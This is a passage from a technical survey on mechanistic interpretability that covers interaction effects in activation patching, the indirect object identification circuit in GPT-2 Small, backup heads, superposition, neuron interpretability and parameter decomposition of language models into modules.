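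Researchers can unroll a recurrent or looped network by treating each pass as a new set of layers. The result is a feed-forward network, on which patching and the layer-by-layer argument both work. The unrolled network can be very deep. The Sokoban network performs nine layers of computation per move, so a 50-move puzzle takes 450 layers. The unrolled copies also share their weights, so Lin's rule for adding counts doesn't apply to them, because it requires losses that share no parameters. A weight is free to vary only if the combined effect of changing it in every pass leaves the outputs the same.

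A fourth option is to solve for both directions at once, as cell biologists do for networks of proteins. *Untangling the signalling wires* (Kholodenko, 2007) explains modular response analysis, which Kholodenko and colleagues published in 2002. Researchers disturb one module at a time, wait until the whole network reaches a new steady state, and measure the total change in each module. They then solve a system of linear equations to find the direct effects. With two modules, the direct effect of module 1 on module 2 is the total change in module 2 divided by the total change in module 1, provided that the disturbance acts directly only on module 1. If the direct effect in each direction is 0.9, a disturbance that would raise module 1 by 1% on its own ends up raising module 1 by 5.26% and module 2 by 4.74%, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.9. A disturbance that acts directly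 on both modules can give false results. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* (Lill, Rukhlenko and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case in which one protein seemed to activate another in one experiment and inhibit it in a second. The two proteins bind to each other, so changing the amount of one directly altered both modules. *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed* (Ventura, Sepulchre and Merajver, 2008) used a mathematical model to show that similar binding can create feedback in chains of proteins that biologists had treated as one-way.

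Direct effects are easier to measure in neural networks than in cells. A researcher can freeze module 2 by patching and measure the effects inside module 1, whereas cell biologists have to infer direct effects from total changes because they cannot easily hold the rest of a cell constant. The researcher can then use the equations in the opposite direction, to calculate the total effect of a loop from the direct effects. The equations are accurate only for small changes and require a steady state, so they suit looped models that settle, such as Parcae, better than they suit Ouro. Using them also takes more data as the interface widens. With three mediating variables in one direction and two in the other, each gain becomes a table of six numbers, and inferring both tables from total changes would take five independent disturbances.

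## Interactions between circuits measured in language models

Researchers who measure how parts of a language model work together use the word "interaction" for both causal influence, which has a direction, and interaction effects. An interaction effect is the amount by which the joint effect of changing two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects. Swapping the two parts does not change this amount, so it cannot show whether dependence runs one way or both ways.

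Either can occur without the other. In the table below, h belongs to module 1 and g to module 2. Each row shows how much an output falls when a researcher sets h, g or both to zero.

| Output | Without h | Without g | Without both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g + 0.5h, with h = 2 and g = 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| max(0, g + h − 6), with h = 2 and g = 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| h + 0.5g, with h = 2 and g = 5 + 0.5h | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | −0.5 |

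Module 2 outputs g + 0.5h, so module 1 affects module 2, but the effects of g and h simply add. In max(0, g + h − 6), neither g nor h affects the other. They show an interaction effect because a later neuron combines them and needs both to activate.

In the last row, g passes on part of h. Removing either h or g removes that part, so the sum of their separate effects counts it twice. A chain can therefore produce an interaction effect even if every step is additive.

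### Two ways to patch one component

Activation patching needs two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two possible directions of patching measure different things:

- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its value from the corrupted prompt. The fall in the output is the natural indirect effect.
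- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its clean value. The rise in the output is the pure indirect effect.

The results can differ because information also flows around the component, through the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Noising tests the component while this bypass carries clean information, and denoising tests it while the bypass carries corrupted information. Let Y(rest, component) be the output for a given state of each. The interaction term is

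INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted),

and the natural indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus INT.

Suppose that on the clean prompt a component contributes 2 and everything else contributes 3, and that both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt. Four runs are enough to calculate the interaction term for any later step that combines the two contributions.

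| Later step | Both clean | Only component clean | Only rest clean | Both corrupted | Noising | Denoising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Passes on only what exceeds 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Adds them, up to a limit of 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the later computation only adds, the output is a function of the component plus a function of the rest. Each function appears in INT with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, so INT is zero. If the later computation has a threshold, the component matters only when the rest is clean, so denoising does not detect it. Noising does not detect the component when the later computation has a limit, because the rest is enough by itself.

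For smooth models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT is the product of the change in the component, an average second derivative of the output, and the change in the bypass. This extends the second-derivative measure of Lange and colleagues from very small changes to changes of any size. The formula also implies that the result depends on the prompts. When the prompts in a pair differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a task where the corrupted prompts used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

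A small interaction term may therefore reflect an easy comparison rather than a modular network. It may also arise because the network is artificial. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component.

### Groups of components

The same idea applies to two groups of components, A and B. If E is the fall in the output when a researcher replaces a group's activations with corrupted ones, the interaction effect is

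E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

Removing either A or B also changes the other's effect by this amount.

For three groups there are three pairs and a further term for what the pairs leave unexplained:

E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C).

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, one for every subset of two or more heads. Treating groups of heads as single parts makes the calculation feasible, but it hides interactions within each group.

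The group formula reverses the sign of INT because it starts from the clean run and removes parts, whereas INT starts from the corrupted run and restores them. In the threshold example, removing the component, the rest or both causes a drop of 2 in each case, so the group formula gives −2 where INT was 2. From here on, "interaction effect" refers to the group formula. If both parts help, a negative value means that each matters less once the other is gone, and a positive value means that each matters more.

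### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most detailed measurements concern indirect object identification, the task Merullo and colleagues studied, in which GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained the behaviour with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven groups. The table lists the groups roughly in the order they act, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

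| Group | Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0 and 3 | Detect that a name has appeared before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2 and 4 | Bring each position information about the token before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5 and 6 | Use that information to detect the repeated name by another route |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | 7 and 8 | Turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name |
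| Name movers | 3 | 9 and 10 | Copy the other name to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9 to 11 | Mostly do similar work, some of them mainly when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 10 and 11 | Lower the score of the correct name |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. They used 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same wording, but the corrupted one had three different names, so no name appeared twice. They removed a head by replacing its activations with those from the corrupted prompt.

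Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the circuit and the other heads worked independently, removing all 144 would have lowered it by 6.19. Removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the circuit alone did. The interaction effect is the difference, −2.52 (the figures are rounded). The logit difference fell less when all the heads were removed than when only the circuit was removed on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result was not due to a few unusual prompts.

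The heads outside the circuit therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, pushing the model towards the wrong name. A researcher who studied only the intact model would predict the wrong sign for their effect without the circuit.

This is evidence against treating the circuit as a module nearly independent of the rest of the model. It isn't decisive, because the test combines circuit activations from a prompt without a repeated name with other activations from a prompt that has one, which never happens in normal use. The interaction effect of −2.52 also doesn't show how wide the interface is, since an effect of any size could pass through a single mediating variable.

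### Serial dependence

Interactions between smaller groups are easier to interpret. The following table lists some of the measurements. L8H6, for example, means head 6 in layer 8.

| Head | Removed first | Head's effect before | Head's effect after | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 (induction) | L8H6 (inhibition) | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| L10H10 (backup) | All name movers | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
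| L10H2 (backup) | All name movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| L11H2 (backup) | All name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| L10H7 (negative) | L8H6 (inhibition) | −1.25 | −0.62 | 0.63 |

The inhibition heads depend on the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads for the position of the repeated name. All 36 pairs of one inhibition head and one of these earlier heads had negative interaction effects, from −0.004 to −0.503. Removing either head in a pair had less effect once the other was gone, as happens when components act in a chain.

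We know the direction of the chain from the architecture, not from the numbers alone, because a head in layer 8 cannot affect one in layer 5 within a forward pass. We also can't tell from the numbers whether all these heads belong to one module. In a chain, an interaction effect measures how much of the behaviour passes through both parts, not how many variables connect them. The results would also fit two modules with a small one-way interface, since Merullo and colleagues found that a duplicate-token head reaches the inhibition heads mainly through two narrow components.

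### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the three name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect on the output then exceeded a threshold. They admit that their choice of eight was somewhat arbitrary.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both sets of heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

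A positive interaction effect like this could arise in two ways. The name movers might influence the backup heads, so that removing the name movers changes the backup heads' activations. Or the activations might stay the same while a later step with a limit makes the backup heads' contribution count for more. To separate these explanations, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backup heads at their normal outputs. Freezing them would make no difference if they did not respond to the removal, but the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so at least part of the interaction effect comes from causal influence.

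The position of the heads supports this. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so they cannot influence the two backup heads in layer 9. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects of only 0.01 and 0.03 between these two heads and the name movers. The larger effects all involve backup heads in layers 10 and 11. However, two backup heads in layer 10, L10H10 and L10H1, also hardly responded, so being in a later layer does not guarantee a large effect.

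It therefore seems wrong to treat the eight heads as a single spare module. Three of the four that most resemble name movers contributed about as much to the task with the name movers as without them. L11H2 went from hurting performance to helping it. The choice of replacement values may also matter, because Wang and colleagues used averages over many prompts, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from one corrupted prompt.

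Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation attributed to "backup" heads comes from an ordinary connection that is always active, not from a head that waits until another one fails. A small change to the chain in the first table illustrates their idea. Let the output again be h + 0.5g, with h = 2, but let g be 5 − 0.5h, so that h lowers g. Setting g to zero lowers the output by 2 while h is present and by 2.5 once h is removed. The interaction effect is +0.5 instead of −0.5, so g looks like a backup for h, although no new mechanism switches on. The connection from h to g has a negative weight, so removing h raises g from 4 to 5.

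To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different doses, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the opposite version of the statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the answer, and fitted the formula

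contribution = own part + slope × dose.

Of 81 directions the neurons could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Fifty-two of these had negative slopes, so they worked against the signal and appeared to compensate when it weakened, while the other 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the task with names in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the formula, all with negative slopes.

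If this explanation is right, backup behaviour is often just one-way dependence with a negative connecting weight, which would make it easier to describe in terms of modules. The evidence is still narrow, because most of it comes from a single true-or-false task and the researchers chose directions linked to words about truth and falsehood. A smooth curve also looks nearly straight over a short range, and the responses did level off at larger doses.

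Similar compensation occurs outside attention heads. Earlier researchers had described GPT-2 Small's first MLP layers mostly as a chain when the model continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing layer 1 reduced performance by 0.37 and removing layer 2 reduced it by 0.52, but removing both reduced it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. This positive interaction effect suggests that the layers partly substitute for each other, which layers in a simple chain would not do.

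### Heads whose harm is conditional

The negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, so removing them improves performance. This effect depends on the inhibition heads. Without the inhibition head L8H6, the effect of the negative name mover L10H7 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62, and that of the other negative name mover, L11H10, shrank from −0.83 to −0.41. All eight pairs of an inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interaction effects.

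Backup heads also have positive interaction effects with the name movers, but for a different reason. Removing the name movers makes a backup head matter more, whereas removing an inhibition head makes a negative name mover matter less. The second interaction is positive only because the negative name mover's own effect is negative. The negative name mover depends on the inhibition head serially, as in the induction heads, except that the last head in the chain harms performance instead of helping it.

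Grouping heads by the sign of their interaction effects would therefore mix up different relationships. Separating helpful and harmful heads into different modules would also be a mistake, since both kinds rely on the same inhibition heads. L10H7 also stops being harmful once the name movers are removed, when its effect becomes +0.27.

### Combining and removing whole circuits

If two circuits are separate modules, combining them should preserve what each can do. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this in a small transformer (58 million parameters) trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept as few activations as possible while preserving the model's output, and replaced the rest with averages. The resulting circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations.

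They then combined two circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. In the table, given the input ABC, "copy" returns ABC, "echo" returns ABCC, "repeat" returns ABCABC and "reverse" returns CBA.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The combined circuit could echo, which neither circuit could do alone. This suggests that the circuits contain reusable parts. But the combined circuit almost completely lost the ability to reverse, so the two circuits did not behave like independent modules. Some of this loss may be due to the method, which replaced everything outside the combined circuit with averages from the repeat task. These averages may not suit the reverse task.

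The circuits also shared more activations than expected by chance. The reverse and swap circuits each kept about 16% of the activations. Of the activations kept by either circuit, 42% were kept by both, compared with about 9% for two random sets of that size. Despite this overlap, the reverse circuit solved only 1% of the swap task, in which the first and last symbols change places.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than others. They used five larger models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a more varied set of six tasks, including addition, logic, the task with names and science questions.

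For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model with a fast approximation of patching and kept the highest-scoring 10%. They did this separately with two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They found circuits once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. To test a circuit, they set its activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. The table gives results for both approximations.

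| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific. Removing the circuit for addition could hurt performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. The neuron circuits were fairly specific, except on the task with names, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. They were not consistent, so they describe individual examples better than a task. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse dictionary learning were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

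Large shared blocks explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks may do general work that every task needs. If so, each shared block could be a module, and a circuit would be a route through several modules rather than a module itself.

However, the scoring method may exaggerate the overlap. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of task. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found more specific circuits by considering only attention heads and scoring whole sets of heads at once. It tested circuits of up to about 25 heads in three models.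 Removing a circuit did 65% as much damage to its own task as removing every head would. For other tasks, the figure was about 17%. Both figures are averages over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

### Errors to remove or information to use

Researchers disagree about what to do with interaction effects. Some think these effects distort measurements of what each part does. *Slaying the Hydra* compares the problem to two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw seems to have had no effect. To see its effect, we have to suppose that Billy's rock misses.

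In a network, the equivalent is to hold later components at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. With ordinary patching in GPT-2 Small, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74, which suggests that the backups contribute more. With later heads also held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This corrected ranking describes the intact model better. But holding all later heads fixed while searching for circuits did not generally help. It made the circuits in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B worse on every measure, and in Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but worsened the other measures.

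Vaidyanathan and colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that researchers should use interaction effects rather than try to eliminate them. Ranking heads by their pure indirect effect removes the interaction term but introduces new errors. The name mover L9H9 correctly rises from 12th place to first, but only one of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads remains in the top 26, whereas ordinary noising includes all nine. These heads affect the output through later heads that also need clean information from elsewhere, so restoring one of them in an otherwise corrupted run has almost no effect.

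Gong and colleagues used interactions between heads to search for backup heads, ranking each head by how much its effect grew after they removed a chosen group. When they removed the name movers, a random backup head ranked above a random non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was only 40% when they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are removed and not just to the amount of damage.

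Both approaches are reasonable, but for different questions. It makes sense to stop other heads from compensating when measuring what a head contributes in the intact model. But someone who wants to divide the model into modules needs to know how much the effect of one part depends on another, and correcting for interactions would discard that information. They would also need tests such as freezing, because the interaction effect alone doesn't show whether one part influences the other.

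It is less clear how well interaction effects can guide a search for modules in unfamiliar parts of a model, because most of these studies could check their results against groups that Wang and colleagues had already found by hand. When Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of compensation for four kinds of attention head, the two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

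## Circuits that share neurons, and modules made of parameters

The argument from free parameters begins by assigning every direction in a network's activations to one module. That step fails if the network runs more circuits than it has directions at right angles to each other. A layer with 768 dimensions has only 768 such directions, so a thousand circuits would have to share them. No division of the activations could then give each circuit its own module.

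### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions are not quite at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this when few features are present at a time.

For example, a layer can represent three features in two dimensions using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer has one ReLU neuron per feature, which measures how far the activations lie along that feature's direction.

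| Features present | Activations | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered at full strength, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature belonged to a different circuit, three circuits would share two dimensions. Giving the first two features' directions to two separate modules would leave no independent direction for the third, because its direction is a combination of the other two.

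Interference is weaker in wide layers. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. With ten other features present, the interference in a reading is about 0.11, but with 200 it is about 0.51, half the strength of the signal. Superposition therefore depends on most features being absent from most inputs.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are only weak evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that orthogonal features also produce such neurons if they don't line up with individual neurons. A rotation can separate these features, so modules made of subspaces would still work. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can separate them all.

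### Many small circuits in one network

Storing many features is easier than computing with them. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) sketches a way to compress many small networks into one large network. How many fit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters rather than their number of neurons.

A simplified design shows how circuits can share neurons without interfering with each other much. Suppose 3,000 circuits each need one neuron, but the large network has only 1,000. The design copies each circuit's neuron onto ten of the 1,000, chosen at random, and the next layer averages the ten copies. Each neuron in the large network then serves about 30 circuits, but any two circuits share only 0.1 neurons on average. If three circuits are active on an input, each has an 82% chance that neither of the others uses any of its ten neurons. When there is overlap,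 usually only one of the circuit's ten copies is wrong.

Such a network has no modules in the sense of separate groups of activations. A neuron shared by 30 circuits connects 435 pairs of them, and the circuits in each pair can influence each other. Yet a researcher could understand one circuit without knowing anything about the others, because they affect it only as noise.

The noise arises because each weight matrix is the sum of all the circuits' weights, so most terms in a neuron's input belong to circuits other than the one of interest. A comment under *Circuits in Superposition* explains that these terms behave like random vectors at nearly right angles, so they mostly don't reinforce each other. A hundred terms of size 0.01 add up to about 0.1 instead of 1.

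That is tolerable for one layer, but the noise from one layer enters the next. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) reports that the original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors grow too large. A slightly changed construction fixes the problem.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework by setting the weights of an MLP by hand so that it performed many rotations of two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment there, the corrected version works when

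T (d/D)² < 0.004,

where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each and D the width of the large network. Since a layer's weights grow with the square of its width, the circuits may use only about 0.4% as many parameters as the large network has. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d of them would fit. Sharing therefore helps only when D is more than 250 times d. With circuits four neurons wide, a network 1,000 neurons wide gains nothing, whereas one 10,000 wide could hold 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500.

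In theory, the gains can be larger. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proved that networks of width d can imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, if extra layers correct the errors. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit the interference each neuron receives. The small model it studies, trained to compute the logical AND of many pairs of inputs, had dense circuits instead.

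### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in real models are much less mixed than most of the field had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) of Goodfire treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

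According to Cammarata, many neurons look mixed because they grow outwards from one concept during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The exact percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing, and Cammarata advises against relying on them too heavily.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's uses by the circuits it took part in, rather than by the texts that activated it. Most neurons had a single use or one clearly dominant use. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated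 uses.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

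If Cammarata's estimate is right, researchers could assign most poles to one module each. The 7% with two related jobs might cause little trouble, since both jobs could fall inside the same module. Shone and Dunlap's result is less helpful, because a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once can still serve unrelated circuits at different times. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron has one job, but putting it in a module for computing would remove it from a module for religion. It could instead belong to a small separate module that both circuits use. Neurons with one job each would therefore make modules easier to find, but would not make every circuit a module.

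Superposition can also occur in the residual stream between MLP neurons when the neurons themselves are free of it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained model but not in its MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the residual stream has more need for compression. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed has four layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, which all write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so there are 16 neurons per dimension. In a model of this kind, neurons might divide neatly into modules while the values that pass between the modules overlap.

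### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids having to decide which module owns a direction. It divides the weights into components, and components of different modules can read from the same activations. The components should meet three requirements:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- Only a few of them matter on any input.
- Each one is simple. Without this requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

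The example with three features shows how this can work. The weights that read the features form three rows: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let each row be one component. If only feature 1 is present, the first component supplies 1 and the others supply −0.5 each, which ReLU turns into zero. Removing the second component, half of the third, or both leaves the output at 1, 0, 0. Only one component matters on this input, although all three read from the same two dimensions. (Each component feeds a single neuron here to keep the arithmetic simple, but in general it can feed many.)

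Researchers have developed this idea through three methods.

| Method | Published | What the pieces are | How it tests which pieces matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | January 2025 | Vectors as large as the whole network | Estimates their effects from gradients |
| Stochastic | June 2025 | Rank-one parts of single weight matrices | Removes the others in random amounts |
| Adversarial | April 2026 | Rank-one parts of single weight matrices | Also searches for the most damaging amounts |

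The first method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, uses a lot of memory because each component takes as much as the whole network. A hundred components of a 67-million-parameter model would take 6.7 billion numbers. A rank-one piece, called a subcomponent, reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, it takes only 3,840 numbers. A singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but never into more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. Parameter decomposition allows more, so it can separate circuits in superposition.

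In the two later methods, an additional network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can shrink by any amount, together with any other unimportant subcomponents, without changing the output. Training penalises both high values and changes in the model's predictions.

The requirement that unimportant subcomponents can shrink in any combination is strict. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 3, so both count as important.

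Random tests can miss smaller cancellations. Suppose that 50 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and 50 others each subtract 0.1. Shrinking each of the 100 by a random amount typically shifts the output by about 0.3. An adversarial test that removes only the 50 positive ones lowers it by 5. This is why the 2026 method searches for damaging combinations during training.

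Parameter decomposition is related to the 2024 argument from free parameters, which counted only directions that left the output unchanged on every training input. In parameter decomposition, different directions can be free on different inputs, because a subcomponent that can be removed on some input without changing the output gives a free direction for that input. The method can therefore separate mechanisms that the whole dataset needs but no single input uses together.

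### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied the adversarial method to all 24 weight matrices in their language model's four layers. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 played any appreciable role. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at each token position.

Keeping only the important subcomponents made the model noticeably worse. The last column of the table shows what share of the original model's total training computation had been used when its loss was the same as the reduced model's.

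| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones shrunk in random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The average of 205 corresponds to the fourth row. It describes a working language model, but its predictions match those the original made about an eighth of the way through its training. The missing performance might come from many small effects that the decomposition treats as unimportant.

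The decomposition is also only partly robust to deliberate attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search to choose which supposedly unimportant subcomponents to shrink, and measured how far the predictions moved, with zero meaning no change. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable, but shrinking some combinations of these subcomponents clearly changes the predictions a great deal.

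One result suggests that the subcomponents reflect something in the model and not just the method's settings. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, using a slightly different way of counting. By contrast, the number of sparse features in use from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers, grew almost in proportion to the number available. Linsefors takes the fact that there are fewer MLP subcomponents than MLP neurons as further evidence against superposition in those neurons. However, a decomposition that missed rare circuits would also give a low count.

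### From subcomponents to components

Each subcomponent lies within a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same token positions. Their method looks for the grouping with the shortest total description:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α r).

Here s is the number of positions where a group matters, k is the number of groups, and r is the number of subcomponents in the group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the group in use. The second term measures the length of the description of the group's contents, and the researchers choose α to set its weight.

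Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so log₂ k is 10. Two single subcomponents each matter at 100 positions, and at 50 of these they matter together. Merging them gives a group of two that matters at 150 positions. If we ignore the small change in k, the costs are:

| α | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 | 150 × (10 + 2) = 1,800 |
| 10 | 200 × (10 + 10) = 4,000 | 150 × (10 + 20) = 4,500 |

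Merging is better with α = 1 and worse with α = 10. More generally, if two such subcomponents occur together a fraction q of the time, merging pays when

α < q/(1 − q) × (log₂ k)/2.

In this example, the limit is 5. (The printed formula for the change in cost uses the number of positions where both groups matter. It should use the number where at least one of them does, which is what leads to the rule above.)

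The program starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing at random among the few best pairs to avoid getting stuck. Once only one group is left, the researchers go back to the stage at which further merging stopped lowering the objective. They rarely used these groups in their analyses because most subcomponents were already interpretable alone.

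The objective depends on which subcomponents occur together, not on whether they affect each other. Separate detectors for ducks and shadows could end up in one component because ducks cast shadows. Showing that a component found this way is a module therefore requires measuring interactions.

### Interactions where subcomponents meet

Components can still affect each other after the weights are divided among them. If two subcomponents feed the same neuron, their contributions add before the nonlinear function, so one can change how the neuron responds to the other.

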